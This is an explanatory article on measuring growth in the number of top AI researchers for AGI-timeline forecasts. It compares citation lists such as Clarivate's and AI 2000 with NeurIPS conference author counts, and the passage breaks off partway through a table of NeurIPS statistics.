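# Counting top AI researchers by conference papers and citations

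## What an elite count of AI researchers is

An elite count of AI researchers is the number of people in a given year who pass a stated test of quality, such as having a paper at one of the field's top conferences or a place on a list of highly cited authors. A headcount instead includes everyone active in AI research that year and counts them equally. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), for example, tracks the number of authors in five branches of the field. Think tanks use elite counts mostly to compare countries. Forecasters want to use them to measure how fast the effort going into AI research has grown, but most existing counts are poorly suited to that purpose.

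The need comes up in work on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. For his 2021 Open Philanthropy report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson wanted the average growth rate in the number of AI researchers, "ideally controlling for their quality". None of his sources reported it, and the figures he could derive from them ranged from 3% to 21% a year. He settled for growth in peer-reviewed papers, which he put at 11.4% a year.

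### Why the forecast needs a growth rate

Davidson's effort-based prior is a probability of AGI by a given date that depends on past and future research effort, not on a judgement of how close current systems are. The unit of effort is the researcher-year, which is one researcher working for one year. Economists measure research similarly. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) names dollars and full-time-equivalent researchers as the typical measures of input.

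In Davidson's preferred version of the prior, each 1% increase in total researcher-years is one attempt at AGI, and all attempts have the same unknown chance of success. The first-trial probability is the chance of success that the forecaster gives to the first attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains the simpler version, in which each calendar year is an attempt. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, total researcher-years eventually grow at the same rate. That rate then determines the number of attempts per year, which is about three at 3% growth and about nineteen at 21%.

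Davidson compares g_act, the actual growth rate of AI research effort, with g_exp, the rate expected of a typical research field. He mainly uses 4.3% for g_exp, the growth rate of the effective number of researchers in US research and development from 1930 to 2014. On his central assumptions, raising g_act from 3% to 21% increases the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 3% to 11%.

Because the attempts are percentage increases, the size of the count doesn't affect the forecast. An elite count changes the forecast only if the top of the field has grown faster or slower than the whole. If the elite were always a tenth of the field, for example, an elite count would give the same forecast as total headcount.

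Some old evidence suggests that higher-quality research grows more slowly than research overall. Jonah Sinick and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for "quality-adjusted researcher years" as an input to AI forecasts, but could not find a meaningful growth estimate. They reproduce a summary of work by the historian Derek de Solla Price, who found in 1961 that science doubled about every 15 years. Measures of higher-quality science doubled every 20 years (3.5% a year), and measures of lower-quality science every 10 (7.2% a year). Price studied all of science, mostly over three centuries or more, so his findings are a weak guide to AI since 2010.

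Recent conference figures point the other way. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, or about 26% a year, which is above the top of Davidson's range. (One of the five did not meet in 2014, which flatters the growth a little.)

The disagreement may come mostly from the cut-off rule that every elite count uses to decide how many people pass. The rule may be a fixed number, a fixed share of the field, the square root of the field's size, or a fixed standard that any number of people can meet. A list of exactly 100 names never grows, however fast the field expands. Interpreting growth in any elite series therefore requires separating the part that comes from researchers from the part that comes from the rule that selects them.

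Most talent studies avoid the problem because they have a different aim. The think tank MacroPolo runs the best-known tracker, and its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* sets out the tracker's questions: where top-tier researchers come from, where they work today, and what their career paths are. Percentages from one year's sample can answer all of these. But country shares add up to 100% every year, whether the total has doubled or stayed the same, so two editions of a tracker can show how the shares changed without providing a value for g_act.

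### The figures Davidson had

His appendix lists what was available around 2020:

- attendance at the largest AI conferences, up 21% a year from 2011 to 2018
- AI publications in OECD data, up 9% a year from 1980 to 2019 but only 3% a year over the last ten years
- an unpublished estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, which bounds growth in the number of researchers between 3% and 12%
- a worldwide total of 200,000 from the Chinese company Tencent, which implies 17% a year if the field began with 10 people in 1956
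- a count of 22,400 published researchers, up 19% in a year, which implies 13% a year from the same start
- peer-reviewed AI papers, up 11.4% a year on average over twenty years

Only the 22,400 figure has any quality filter. VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019) describes it as the number of people who wrote a paper for a top AI conference in 2018 (Davidson dates it to 2019). That number was 19% higher than in 2017 and 36% higher than in 2015, an average increase of just under 11% a year since 2015. The same talent report, by Jean-François Gagné of Element AI, also found that the number of self-described AI professionals on LinkedIn rose 66% in one year, so annual growth rates based on the report range from about 11% to 66%, depending on the measure and period.

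The 11.4% annual growth rate comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), a yearly statistical survey of the field that takes its paper counts from Elsevier's Scopus database. It is hard to reconcile with *Introducing the AI Index 2019 Report*, which states that the volume of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by "more than 300%" between 1998 and 2018. A fourfold rise over twenty years is about 7% a year compounded, whereas 11.4% would mean nearly a ninefold rise. A ninefold rise is technically "more than 300%", but that would be a strange way to describe it. The 11.4% may be a plain average of yearly growth rates, which exceeds the compound rate whenever growth is uneven, and the prior needs the compound rate.

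Using paper counts as a proxy for the number of researchers looks more defensible now than it did then. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) finds that growth in the number of publishing authors accounts for nearly all the growth in papers, across preprints, conference submissions and a large bibliography of computer science. Papers may therefore track headcount well enough, but headcount combines people with very different levels of output. The study measures output by fractional count, in which each paper is worth 1, divided equally among its authors. Mean output rose by more than 40% among computer scientists who kept posting preprints, but the overall mean barely changed because newcomers produced less.

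### How machine-learning conferences select papers

Most sciences publish mainly in journals, but machine learning relies far more on conferences, above all NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, dating from 1987), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations, founded in 2013). *Introducing the AI Index 2019 Report* reports that AI accounts for 9% of all published conference papers and 3% of peer-reviewed journal papers.

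There is also evidence that the leading conferences better reflect the field's important work. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compared the text of NeurIPS and ICML papers with that of 579,973 machine-learning papers from all venues and found the general literature less closely tied to the rise of deep learning. NeurIPS (2026) is now also including 88 papers from three journals in its December meeting to bring them to a wider audience.

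A count that leaves out journals still misses the faster-growing part of the literature. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers 41 conferences and 139 journals, finds that over three decades journal papers increased 18-fold and conference papers 8-fold. Measured growth is therefore roughly 10% a year or 7%, depending only on which type of venue is counted.

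All three conferences use a similar review process, which NeurIPS (2026) describes in its handbook. Authors submit a paper of at most nine pages with their names removed. Reviewers, other researchers in the field, score it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors reply to the reviews in writing. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then leads a discussion among the reviewers and decides whether to accept the paper after consulting a senior area chair. NeurIPS tells reviewers to judge papers on their merits and says they need not match the conference's usual acceptance rate.

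All this concerns the main track, the main programme of peer-reviewed papers, which excludes workshops and special tracks. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions and 5,290 acceptances. Most accepted papers become posters, which their authors present in person to attendees who stop by. A smaller number are labelled spotlights, and a very few become orals, which the organisers select for talks. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* lists 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals for 2025. An elite count can set its cutoff at any of these tiers.

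However, conferences select papers rather than people, so anyone counting elite researchers has to work from author lists. Each name on each paper is an author slot, and someone with three papers fills three slots, which the counter must merge. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the mean number of authors per accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, partly because of real collaboration and partly because the custom for who gets listed became more generous. Tripling over 37 years is growth of about 3% a year, so the number of slots would rise at that rate even if the number of papers stayed the same. A fractional count, which divides one credit per paper among its authors, removes this effect, but its total for a conference is just the number of papers.

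### What a citation measures

A citation is an entry in one paper's bibliography that points to another paper. People who count citations treat each one as a sign that later researchers used the earlier work, or at least had to take account of it.

A small share of scientists receives a large share of citations. If citations track contribution even loosely, a headcount that treats a first-time co-author the same as a leading researcher is a poor measure of the effort that advances the field.

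MacroPolo explains why it chose conference acceptance over citations. Survey papers collect citations because they are convenient to cite, and a paper on a very narrow topic may collect them because there is nothing else to cite. Groups of authors trade citations, and cultural bias affects whose work gets noticed. Journal editors can also inflate citation counts. Sinick and his co-author relay the case of the *Journal of Banking and Finance*, whose impact factor (roughly, citations per recent article) fell from 2.731 to 0.748 when self-citations were excluded.

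### Three families of measure

| Family | What it counts | How far back it goes | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation lists | People whose citations put them above a cut-off | The databases reach back decades; the lists themselves mostly date from this century | Database owners such as Clarivate and Elsevier, and university groups using their data |
| Conference authorship | People with an accepted paper, or an oral, in a given year | 1987 for NeurIPS, 2013 for ICLR | The conferences publish the papers; researchers and sites such as Paper Copilot do the counting |
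| Sampled trackers | Authors of a sample of accepted papers, with the education and employer of each | The 2019 conference | Think tanks, chiefly MacroPolo |

The families overlap because a sampled tracker starts from conference author lists, so any fault in conference selection also affects the tracker. The tracker's sample size does not measure growth. MacroPolo's sample rose from 675 authors for 2019 to 867 for 2022 because MacroPolo drew more papers and those papers had more authors.

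### Three tests for any count

If acceptance gets easier, the count of elite researchers rises even if there are no more good researchers. It is hard to establish whether NeurIPS has kept its standard constant. The 2025 chairs say that lack of space played a negligible role in decisions, which were on balance consistent with earlier standards. Yet the acceptance rate was 21.6% in 2019, 25.7% in 2022 and 24.5% in 2025, while submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. A fixed standard would produce so steady a rate only if the mix of strong and weak submissions had also held steady, which is possible. Alternatively, NeurIPS may in practice accept a fixed share of papers, in which case a count of its authors largely follows the number of submissions.

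A fixed citation threshold also becomes easier to reach over time, because papers cite more work than they used to. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* reports that the average NeurIPS bibliography grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022.

The NeurIPS chairs write that the conference's growth makes reviewing noisier, with more first-time area chairs and more submissions on topics that few existing reviewers know well. Passing review may therefore become a less reliable sign of quality. Steady noise would barely distort a growth rate, since roughly the same proportion of people would pass by luck every year, but when noise rises, luck accounts for a growing share of those who pass.

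TechHQ's *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* notes that the talent report behind the 22,400 figure acknowledges it may leave out private labs, think tanks and independent researchers. Here too, the gap distorts measured growth only if its relative size changes over time. If the true elite doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 in ten years, but half of the 2,000 had moved to companies that do not publish by the end, the count would be 1,000 in both years and would show no growth instead of 7% a year.

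## Citation lists and the growth rate built into each cut-off

A citation list's cut-off rule can determine the list's growth rate before the compiler looks at any researcher. In a hypothetical field, the number of authors doubles every three years, or grows 26% a year, from 10,000 to 160,000 over twelve years, while the mix of strong and weak researchers stays the same. Four compilers each list the field's elite, starting with the same 100 names and differing only in the cut-off rule they apply.

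### Four rules for one field

As the field grows from 10,000 to 160,000 authors, or 26% a year, a list of the top 100 stays the same length. A list whose length is the square root of the number of authors grows from 100 names to 400, or 12% a year. A list of the top 1% grows from 100 names to 1,600, which is 26% a year, the same rate as the field.

The last compiler uses a fixed cut-off of 1,000 citations. The growth rate built into it depends on how citations are distributed among authors.

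1. A few authors hold a large part of all citations, and a Pareto distribution is a common way to describe such an upper tail. With an exponent of 2, the share of authors with more than c citations is (m/c)², where m is a scale that moves in proportion to the typical author's citations. Doubling the bar cuts the number of people above it to a quarter.
2. At the start, let m be 100. The share of authors above the bar is (100/1,000)² = 1%, or 100 people out of 10,000.
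3. Over the twelve years typical citations double, so m rises to 200 and the share above the bar becomes (200/1,000)² = 4%.
4. Since 4% of 160,000 is 6,400, the list has grown 64-fold. That is six doublings in twelve years, or 41% a year.

| Cut-off rule | Names at the start | Names after 12 years | Growth a year | Citations needed for a place (1,000 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 100 | 100 | 0% | 8,000 |
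| Square root | 100 | 400 | 12% | 4,000 |
| Fixed share | 100 | 1,600 | 26% | 2,000 |
| Fixed bar | 100 | 6,400 | 41% | 1,000 |

The last column comes from the same formula, solved for the citation threshold that leaves the right number of people above it. When a list's length is fixed, growth raises the number of citations needed to get on it. Even a top-100 list therefore contains some information about growth if its compiler publishes the lowest-ranked person's citation count each year.

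The yearly growth factor of a list with a fixed citation bar is the field's growth factor times the growth factor of typical citations raised to the Pareto exponent. Here that is 1.26 × 1.059² ≈ 1.41, or 41% a year. With an exponent of 1 the list would grow 33% a year, and with an exponent of 3, 50%. The assumed doubling of citations in twelve years, which requires growth of 5.9% a year, is fairly realistic for machine learning, where the average NeurIPS bibliography grew about 5% a year from 1987 to 2022. If citations received grew as fast as bibliographies, the list would grow 39% a year.

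All four lists describe the same researchers, but their growth rates span a wider range than the 3% to 21% that Davidson got from his sources. Only the fixed-share list grows at the same rate as the field, so it adds no information to a headcount. Using a square-root list means assuming something close to Price's square-root law, the best-known claim that elites grow more slowly than their fields.

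### AI 2000: a fixed number

AMiner, an academic database developed at Tsinghua University, compiles a yearly list of influential AI scholars called AI 2000. AMiner's *AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Award* (2020) describes a plan to name ten winners a year in each of 20 subfields, for a total of 2,000 over ten years. A committee chooses the leading conferences and journals for each subfield, and AMiner ranks scholars by citations to the papers they published there in the past decade. The top ten win, and the rest of the top 100 receive nominations.

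In the first year, AMiner (2020) announced 200 winners and 1,800 nominees, together 0.8% of the 250,669 scholars who had published 140,377 papers in 43 venues. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *2024 AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Honorable Mention in Information Retrieval* (2024) describes a later edition that kept the target of 2,000 scholars for the decade and the ten-year basis for ranking them. The number of places on the list will therefore stay the same even if the field doubles in size.

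AI 2000 also gives each subfield 100 places, however many people work in it. The subfields include databases, computer graphics, visualisation and computer networks as well as machine learning. Even the list's composition therefore cannot show that machine learning has outgrown the rest.

A top-100 list has the same limit. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025), an article on the business site TMTPOST, reports on a ranking by Dongbi Technology Data and an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. In their data, China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, at least 20% a year, while the list of leading individuals has exactly 100 names.

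### The Stanford/Elsevier list: a number or a share

*Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas, 2020) presents a database of top-cited scientists in every field, built on Elsevier's Scopus. Universities often announce it as "the world's top 2% of scientists". The actual rule, which NOVA University Lisbon reproduces from the 2023 edition, includes scientists who rank among the top 100,000 in all of science, with or without self-citations, or in the top 2% of a subfield.

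The ranking uses a composite called the c-score. According to ECEBM's *Stanford University Names World’s Top 2% Scientists, 2025* (2025), it measures citations rather than number of papers, and accounts for co-authorship and whether the scientist was the sole, first or last author. It includes the h-index, the largest number h for which a person has h papers with at least h citations each.

The two routes have different growth rates. Places in the top 2% of an AI subfield increase exactly as fast as the subfield, 26% a year in the invented example. The other route has a fixed 100,000 places for all of science, so AI researchers compete for them with chemists and doctors. If AI papers gather citations faster than papers in other fields, AI's share of those places rises, and the number of AI researchers who qualify can grow faster than the field. A counter who wants to be able to interpret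 the results should therefore use only one of the two routes.

EdexLive's *IISc, IITs and Jadavpur University feature in Stanford-Elsevier’s top 2% scientists list* (2026) describes the 2026 edition, which covers 22 broad fields and 174 subfields and has separate lists for citation impact over a whole career and in a single year. The press coverage is mostly about countries and universities (for example, 3,898 researchers in India are on the career list), so counting AI researchers requires selecting the relevant subfields from the dataset.

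Corrections to Scopus data can also distort growth between editions. The database's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that the database uses Scopus data unaltered, that only Scopus can correct errors, and that corrections appear in the next yearly edition while earlier editions stay unchanged. If Scopus merges two profiles of the same person, the count falls between editions even though no researcher has left.

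### Clarivate's list: a square root, then screening

Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science citation database, names Highly Cited Researchers every year, currently in 21 broad fields. Its analysts first collect the papers from the past eleven years that rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year (Clarivate, 2023). They count the researchers who wrote those papers and take the square root, which is roughly the number of places in the field. Then they rank the researchers by how many of these papers each has. The field's threshold is the number of papers held by the researcher whose rank equals the square root.

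Ties can push the list above the square root, because everyone who meets the paper threshold and a citation threshold goes forward. Researchers one paper short also go forward if their citations would put them in the top half of those who reached the paper threshold. In Clarivate's example, the field requires 11 papers, and someone with 10 needs 2,920 citations. Of two fictional researchers with 10 papers each, the one with 3,677 citations qualifies for consideration and the one with 1,338 does not.

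The number of researchers selected in each field follows the square root of the number of authors on the field's top 1% of papers, a much smaller population than all of its authors. Clarivate Analytics' *Highly Cited Researchers 2018* (2018) and Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2021* (2021) both give this rule. Clarivate often describes the people it selects as "1 in 1,000" of the world's researchers, but that figure is a result of the selection rather than a fixed share.

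Since 2018 Clarivate has also had a Cross-Field category for people whose top papers are spread over several fields. It divides a person's top papers in each field by the number that field requires, then adds the fractions. Seven papers in a field that requires eight count as 7/8, and three in a field that requires six count as 1/2. A total of 1 or more meets the paper requirement, and citations have to pass a similar sum. Clarivate does not apply a square root to the total.

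The published counts have grown much more slowly than either rule would suggest. Clarivate's 2019 list (Web of Science Group, 2019) named 6,216 people, 3,725 in specific fields and 2,491 in Cross-Field. Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026) reports 3,839 field awards and 3,251 Cross-Field awards, which went to 6,802 people. Nobody can win in both categories, so the field awards must have gone to 3,551 people, fewer than in 2019. The whole list grew 1.3% a year, and all of the increase came from Cross-Field.

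Screening accounts for much of this. After the calculation, analysts remove candidates whose records look anomalous. Clarivate reports removing about 300 candidates (4.5%) in 2021 and about 2,000 (23%) in 2024. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* puts the 2025 figure at about 2,400. Adding these people back to the published lists gives about 6,900 candidates in 2021 and 9,300 in 2025, an increase of nearly 8% a year, while the number of people named rose by 1% a year. Screening, which is unrelated to the size of the field, therefore removed most of the growth that the formula produced.

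Computer Science has 118 of the 7,090 awards in 2026. Squaring that count to undo the square root is an unreliable way to estimate the field's number of authors, because the count is small and squaring roughly doubles any percentage error in it. The 118 awards would imply about 13,900 authors, but if screening had removed 23% of the field's candidates, there would have been 153 before screening, which would imply 23,500 authors.

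The rules have also changed often. The table draws on Clarivate's notices, including *Highly Cited Researchers 2022* (2022) and *Celebrating excellence, elevating integrity standards* (2025).

| Year | Change to Clarivate's list |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Adds the Cross-Field category |
| 2019 | Begins to exclude authors with extreme self-citation |
| 2020 | Drops papers with more than 30 authors in all fields |
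| 2022 | Checks candidates against a database of retracted papers |
| 2023 | Suspends Mathematics; exclusions pass 1,000 |
| 2025 | Restores Mathematics; drops top papers by people excluded in 2024 |
| 2026 | Sets limits on extreme publication volume separately for each field |

About 70% of the people on the 2023 list stayed on it in 2024. After the 2025 changes, the figure was 60%. Outsiders cannot correct for such breaks because Clarivate does not disclose its specific thresholds and may adjust them each year, according to its FAQ page, *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026).

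The list is still useful for tracking composition. infoDOCKET's *New analysis from Clarivate highly cited researchers key trends 2015 2025* (2026) reports that mainland China now has the most Computer Science awards for 2015 to 2025, while the United States led for 2014 to 2024.

### Why citations drift

A citation series can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how many good researchers there are, whichever rule the compiler uses.

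The most obvious problem is time. Clarivate warns in its 2021 report that influence may take many years to show. In a series built on raw counts, the latest years always look weak because their papers have had less time to gather citations. Ranking papers only against others from the same year solves this, but then very recent papers need few citations to reach the top 1%. Clarivate says that people who manipulate citations target very recent papers for this reason. The safest remedy is to leave out the last few years, but this omits much of the growth in a field like AI that doubles every three years. A series that ends three years ago describes the field at half its present size.

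Career totals are worse, because they include people who have stopped working. Clarivate's eleven-year window favours younger researchers by comparison, although someone who has died can stay on the list until their papers fall outside it. A long window also responds slowly when growth speeds up. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year for a decade or more and then begins to grow 26% a year. Three years later its yearly output has doubled, but its total for the past eleven years has risen only from 1,100 to about 1,285, or about 5% a year.

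Field boundaries are a particular problem for AI. Clarivate's *Evaluation and selection* (2025) defines most fields as groups of journals and counts only journal articles and reviews. A researcher who publishes only at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR therefore cannot make the list, and the 118 people named in Computer Science qualified through their journal publications. Someone who writes for computer science, engineering and neuroscience journals may be placed in Cross-Field, where AI cannot be separated from the other 3,251 awards. AI 2000 counts conference papers, but it also covers a good deal of computer science that few people would call AI.

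Citation counts rise when the field grows faster, as they do when bibliographies get longer. If growth rises from 10% to 26% a year, there are 57% more citing papers over the next five years for each paper published in a given year. A fixed citation threshold set before the deep-learning boom therefore became easier to meet during it, even for work of the same quality.

Survey papers can make up a large share of the most-cited papers. According to Clarivate's 2026 analysis, reviews attract four or five times as many citations as regular articles on average, and Clarivate prefers candidates with more original research. Suppose one paper in twenty is a survey, and surveys get four times the citations of other papers and have the same Pareto tail, with an exponent of 2. Surveys are then 16 times as likely to pass a high citation cut-off, and make up 46% of the papers above it. A constant share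 of surveys wouldn't affect growth. But if the share doubled to one paper in ten, the number of papers above the cut-off would rise by 43% without any change in original research.

Shared credit has a similar effect. If every co-author gets full credit for every citation, larger teams raise everyone's total. Authors per NeurIPS paper grow by 3% a year, which alone would make a fixed-bar list with an exponent of 2 grow by about 6% a year if each person's fractional output stayed the same. Clarivate handles the extreme cases by dropping papers with more than 30 authors, but this means that everyone on a 30-author paper gets full credit and would get none if the paper had one more author.

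Citation lists can also be gamed. Clarivate said in 2022 that a place on its Highly Cited Researchers list can bring higher pay and job offers, and that the researchers on it account for 20% of a university's score in the Academic Ranking of World Universities. Some universities pay researchers who work elsewhere to name the university as their main employer. Citation rings, whose members cite one another heavily, are harder to spot than self-citation. Clarivate treats a researcher's influence as narrow if more than half of the citations come from co-authors. It suspended its Mathematics category because citation rates there are so low that a small group can distort the whole field.

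Clarivate feared in 2022 that "in a few years" up to 10% of its candidates might be involved in gaming or misconduct. By 2024 it was excluding 23% of them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Clarivate also excludes people for publishing at extreme rates without accusing them of anything. Both figures also cover all of science, and the rate among AI researchers could be quite different. Still, it would be hard to defend a growth rate calculated without accounting for a change this large.

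### Citations or conference acceptance

MacroPolo prefers conference acceptance because it considers citation counts easier to distort. It adds that citation studies tend to give China a much larger share of AI research, especially when they set a low threshold and include more than 100,000 papers.

The Dongbi data do not fit that pattern very well, because China looks weaker when measured by citations than by papers. Across 96,961 papers, Chinese institutions have 90% as many papers as American ones (31,694 against 35,117) but only 42% as many citations (949,000 against 2.28 million). This suggests that the choice of papers matters more than the choice between citations and publications, but it doesn't refute the pattern, since Dongbi selected high-quality publications and its dataset is just under MacroPolo's 100,000.

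The main argument for citations is that they come from people who later worked on the same problems and had some reason to mention the paper, whereas a reviewer has to guess in advance whether it will matter. Eugene Garfield, who produced the first Science Citation Index in 1964, argued that citations could be trusted because they rest on researchers' own informed judgements. Clarivate, which sells citation data and so is not neutral, claims only a moderate correlation between citations and peer esteem in most fields. It also says that citations reveal influence and usefulness, but that expert judgement is still needed to assess importance and quality.

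MacroPolo concedes that reviewers have their own biases, and that hiding authors' names only partly removes them. Conferences have run some experiments to test how well reviewers' scores predict later citations.

Measuring growth requires a constant standard, which is easier in practice to maintain with citations than with conference acceptances. Anyone with the data can apply the same citation rule to papers from 2014 and 2024, but nobody can have the 2024 reviewers judge the 2014 submissions as they were sent in. The disadvantage is that citations take time to accumulate, while a conference list is complete on the day of the decision.

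### Building a usable citation series

None of the three published lists gives a growth rate that a forecaster could use as it stands, but recomputing the whole series from the underlying data could produce one.

1. Take every year from one snapshot of one database that covers conferences as well as journals. Splicing yearly editions together mixes corrections to the data with real change.
2. Choose the AI venues in advance and keep the same list throughout. Where a new venue has become too important to leave out, report growth with and without it.
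3. Give every paper the same time to gather citations, say the three calendar years after publication. If the citation data are complete to the end of 2025, the series has to stop with the papers of 2022.
4. Remove surveys and self-citations, and divide each paper's citations equally among its authors. Apply any screening for citation rings to all years, including those before the problem became known.
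5. Divide the result by the average for papers of the same subfield and year. This takes out longer bibliographies and the effects of faster growth, and it stops a subfield with heavy citation habits from filling the list.
6. Choose a bar in one base year, such as ten times the average, and keep that multiple for every other year. Count each person who has at least one paper above it that year. This gives a yearly number of people, which is what a sum of researcher-years needs.

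A percentile would not work as the bar, because the top 1% of papers is 1% of papers every year, so the count would grow at the same rate as the field whatever had happened to its best researchers. With a fixed multiple of the average, the share above the bar can change. In the invented field, this bar would still give 26%, because the mix of researchers was assumed to be constant. In a real field, a gap between this series and headcount would mean that citations had become more or less concentrated.

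Such a gap can appear even when a field has gained no good researchers. If a field of 10,000 authors gains another 10,000 whose work nobody cites, but who cite the original authors as heavily as everyone else does, the original authors' citations double. With an exponent of 2, the number above the bar then rises from 100 to 400. Step 5 doesn't correct for this, because total citations and authors have both doubled and the average citations per author are unchanged.

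Averaging only over papers with at least one citation would fix this extreme case. The bar would then double along with the original authors' citations, and the count would return to 100. Real newcomers get a few citations, so the fix is only partial. It would be better to average over papers by authors who already had several years of publications, since a wave of newcomers affects that group less.

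Repeating the count with cut-offs at five and twenty times the average also helps. If the tail is Pareto and keeps its exponent, every cut-off gives the same growth rate. If the rates differ, the shape of the distribution has changed, and whoever does the count should report the range of rates instead of picking one.

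## Counting the authors of accepted and oral papers

From 2019 to 2025, the number of papers in the NeurIPS main track grew by 24% a year, the number of author slots on those papers by about 36%, and the number of orals by about 14%. Any of these could be used to measure growth in the conference's elite. The supply of good researchers can only have grown at one rate, so much of the difference must come from the method used to turn a list of papers into a number of people.

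### Choosing venues and tracks

The choice of venue alone can determine the measured growth rate. Azad and Banu (2024), in *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, analysed 87,137 papers published by 11 AI conferences from 2014 to 2023. The numbers of papers and authors grew at most of these conferences but levelled off at IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence), so an elite count based on IJCAI would show little recent growth. Azad and Banu attribute the plateau to IJCAI's limit of eight submissions per author. This seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because few people submit eight papers to one conference and the limit does not stop newcomers from submitting their first.

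ICLR, by contrast, has grown. abinzzz (2026), who keeps an online index of papers at leading AI and computer-vision conferences, counts 3,703 main-conference papers for 2025. 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, a Chinese-language news report, gives 5,356 for 2026, a rise of 45%.

Pooling several conferences smooths out such jumps but creates other problems. The computer-vision conference ICCV, with 2,701 papers in 2025, meets only every second year, so a pool that includes it rises and falls on a two-year cycle. Pooling also requires merging duplicate authors across conferences. Azad and Banu count each author once per conference per year, so adding their totals would double-count anyone with papers at both NeurIPS and ICML.

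A larger pool of conferences also gives each paper more chances to be accepted. *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (root, 2025), a post on a peer-review forum, reports that some authors rejected by NeurIPS planned to try ICLR or CVPR, another computer-vision conference, next. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance, 58% of papers would get in within three attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a weak paper is likely to be rejected each time, but adding a conference partway through a series of counts still makes it easier for a paper to be counted.

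Anyone counting authors at a conference has to choose which tracks to include. NeurIPS had three in 2025: the main track, datasets and benchmarks, and position papers. Each has its own chairs and selection criteria, according to NeurIPS. NeurIPS (2026) is adding a further track to its December meeting for 88 journal papers, which had already passed review at their journals.

Counting only main-track papers keeps the selection process roughly the same from year to year, but a new track can draw papers away. If people who build datasets start submitting to a datasets track, they drop out of the count even though they are doing the same work as before.

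### Turning names into people

The author lists come from three main sources. OpenReview is the website where NeurIPS and ICLR handle submissions and reviews. DBLP is a free bibliography of computer science whose editors distinguish between some researchers who share a name. The NeurIPS proceedings go back to 1987 but give only the names as printed. For NeurIPS, Paper Copilot uses OpenReview from 2021 onwards and the conference website and proceedings for earlier years.

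OpenReview is the best of these for counting people. NeurIPS requires every author to have an OpenReview profile when submitting, and researchers can keep the same profile when they change employers or submit to another conference. But if a count matches people by profile from 2021 on and by printed name before that, the series has a break in 2021. Running both methods on the later years would show how large the break is.

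A count of author names can be too high because one person appears as both "J. Smith" and "John Smith", or too low because two people share the name John Smith. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists the most frequent author names, led by Li Shen with 25 papers and Dacheng Tao with 24. It prints one name, LEI BAI, in capitals and lists "Large Language Models", "LLM" and three other variants as separate keywords. Paper Copilot apparently does little merging, so a count taken straight from such a page could contain both kinds of error.

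The fraction of authors lost to shared names rises roughly in proportion to the size of the list, because the number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number of authors. If a list of 4,000 people loses 1% this way, a list of 27,000 with the same mix of names loses between 6% and 7%. If the list grows that much over six years, the loss takes more than a percentage point off measured annual growth. The loss is larger if more of the authors have Chinese names, because many names that differ in Chinese characters are spelled the same in Latin letters.

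### Choosing what to count

Suppose a conference accepts two papers. Ana, Ben and Chen wrote the first, and Ana and Dev wrote the second, with the names in that order.

| Unit | Total | What the counter does |
|---|---|---|
| Unique authors | 4 | Counts Ana once |
| Author slots | 5 | Counts Ana twice |
| Fractional count | 2 | Gives Ana 1/3 + 1/2, Ben and Chen 1/3 each, Dev 1/2 |
| Unique first authors | 1 | Counts only Ana |

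Counting unique authors comes closest to what a forecaster needs, because researcher-years measure the work of people rather than papers. But everyone on a paper counts fully, including someone who ran a single experiment, so the total rises when papers list more names. Counting author slots has the same weakness and also counts a prolific author many times, but it requires no name matching.

A fractional count is useful for dividing credit between institutions, which is how MacroPolo uses it. Its total always equals the number of papers, so it adds information about growth only if individuals must reach a threshold to be counted, such as half a paper a year. That threshold gets harder to reach as teams grow. At the average team size in 2019, a researcher needed about two papers to earn half a paper's credit, compared with more than three at the 2025 average.

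Counting only first authors removes almost all the effect of growing teams. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and is often a doctoral student, while the supervisor is listed last. A first-author count therefore leaves out many of the field's leading researchers. It also needs rules for papers that name several people as equal first authors and for theory papers that list everyone alphabetically.

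### NeurIPS year by year

Most of the figures below come from Paper Copilot. The 2022 orals come from MacroPolo, and the 2025 submissions and acceptances come from NeurIPS. In the last column, the 2023 figure is Azad and Banu's count of people. The figures for the other years are estimates of author slots, calculated by multiplying the number of accepted papers by the average number of authors per paper in a sample.

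| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Orals | Orals per 100 submissions | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,420 | 360 | 25.4% | 20 | 1.4 | |
| 2014 | 1,678 | 411 | 24.5% | 20 | 1.2 | |
| 2015 | 1,838 | 403 | 21.9% | 15 | 0.8 | |
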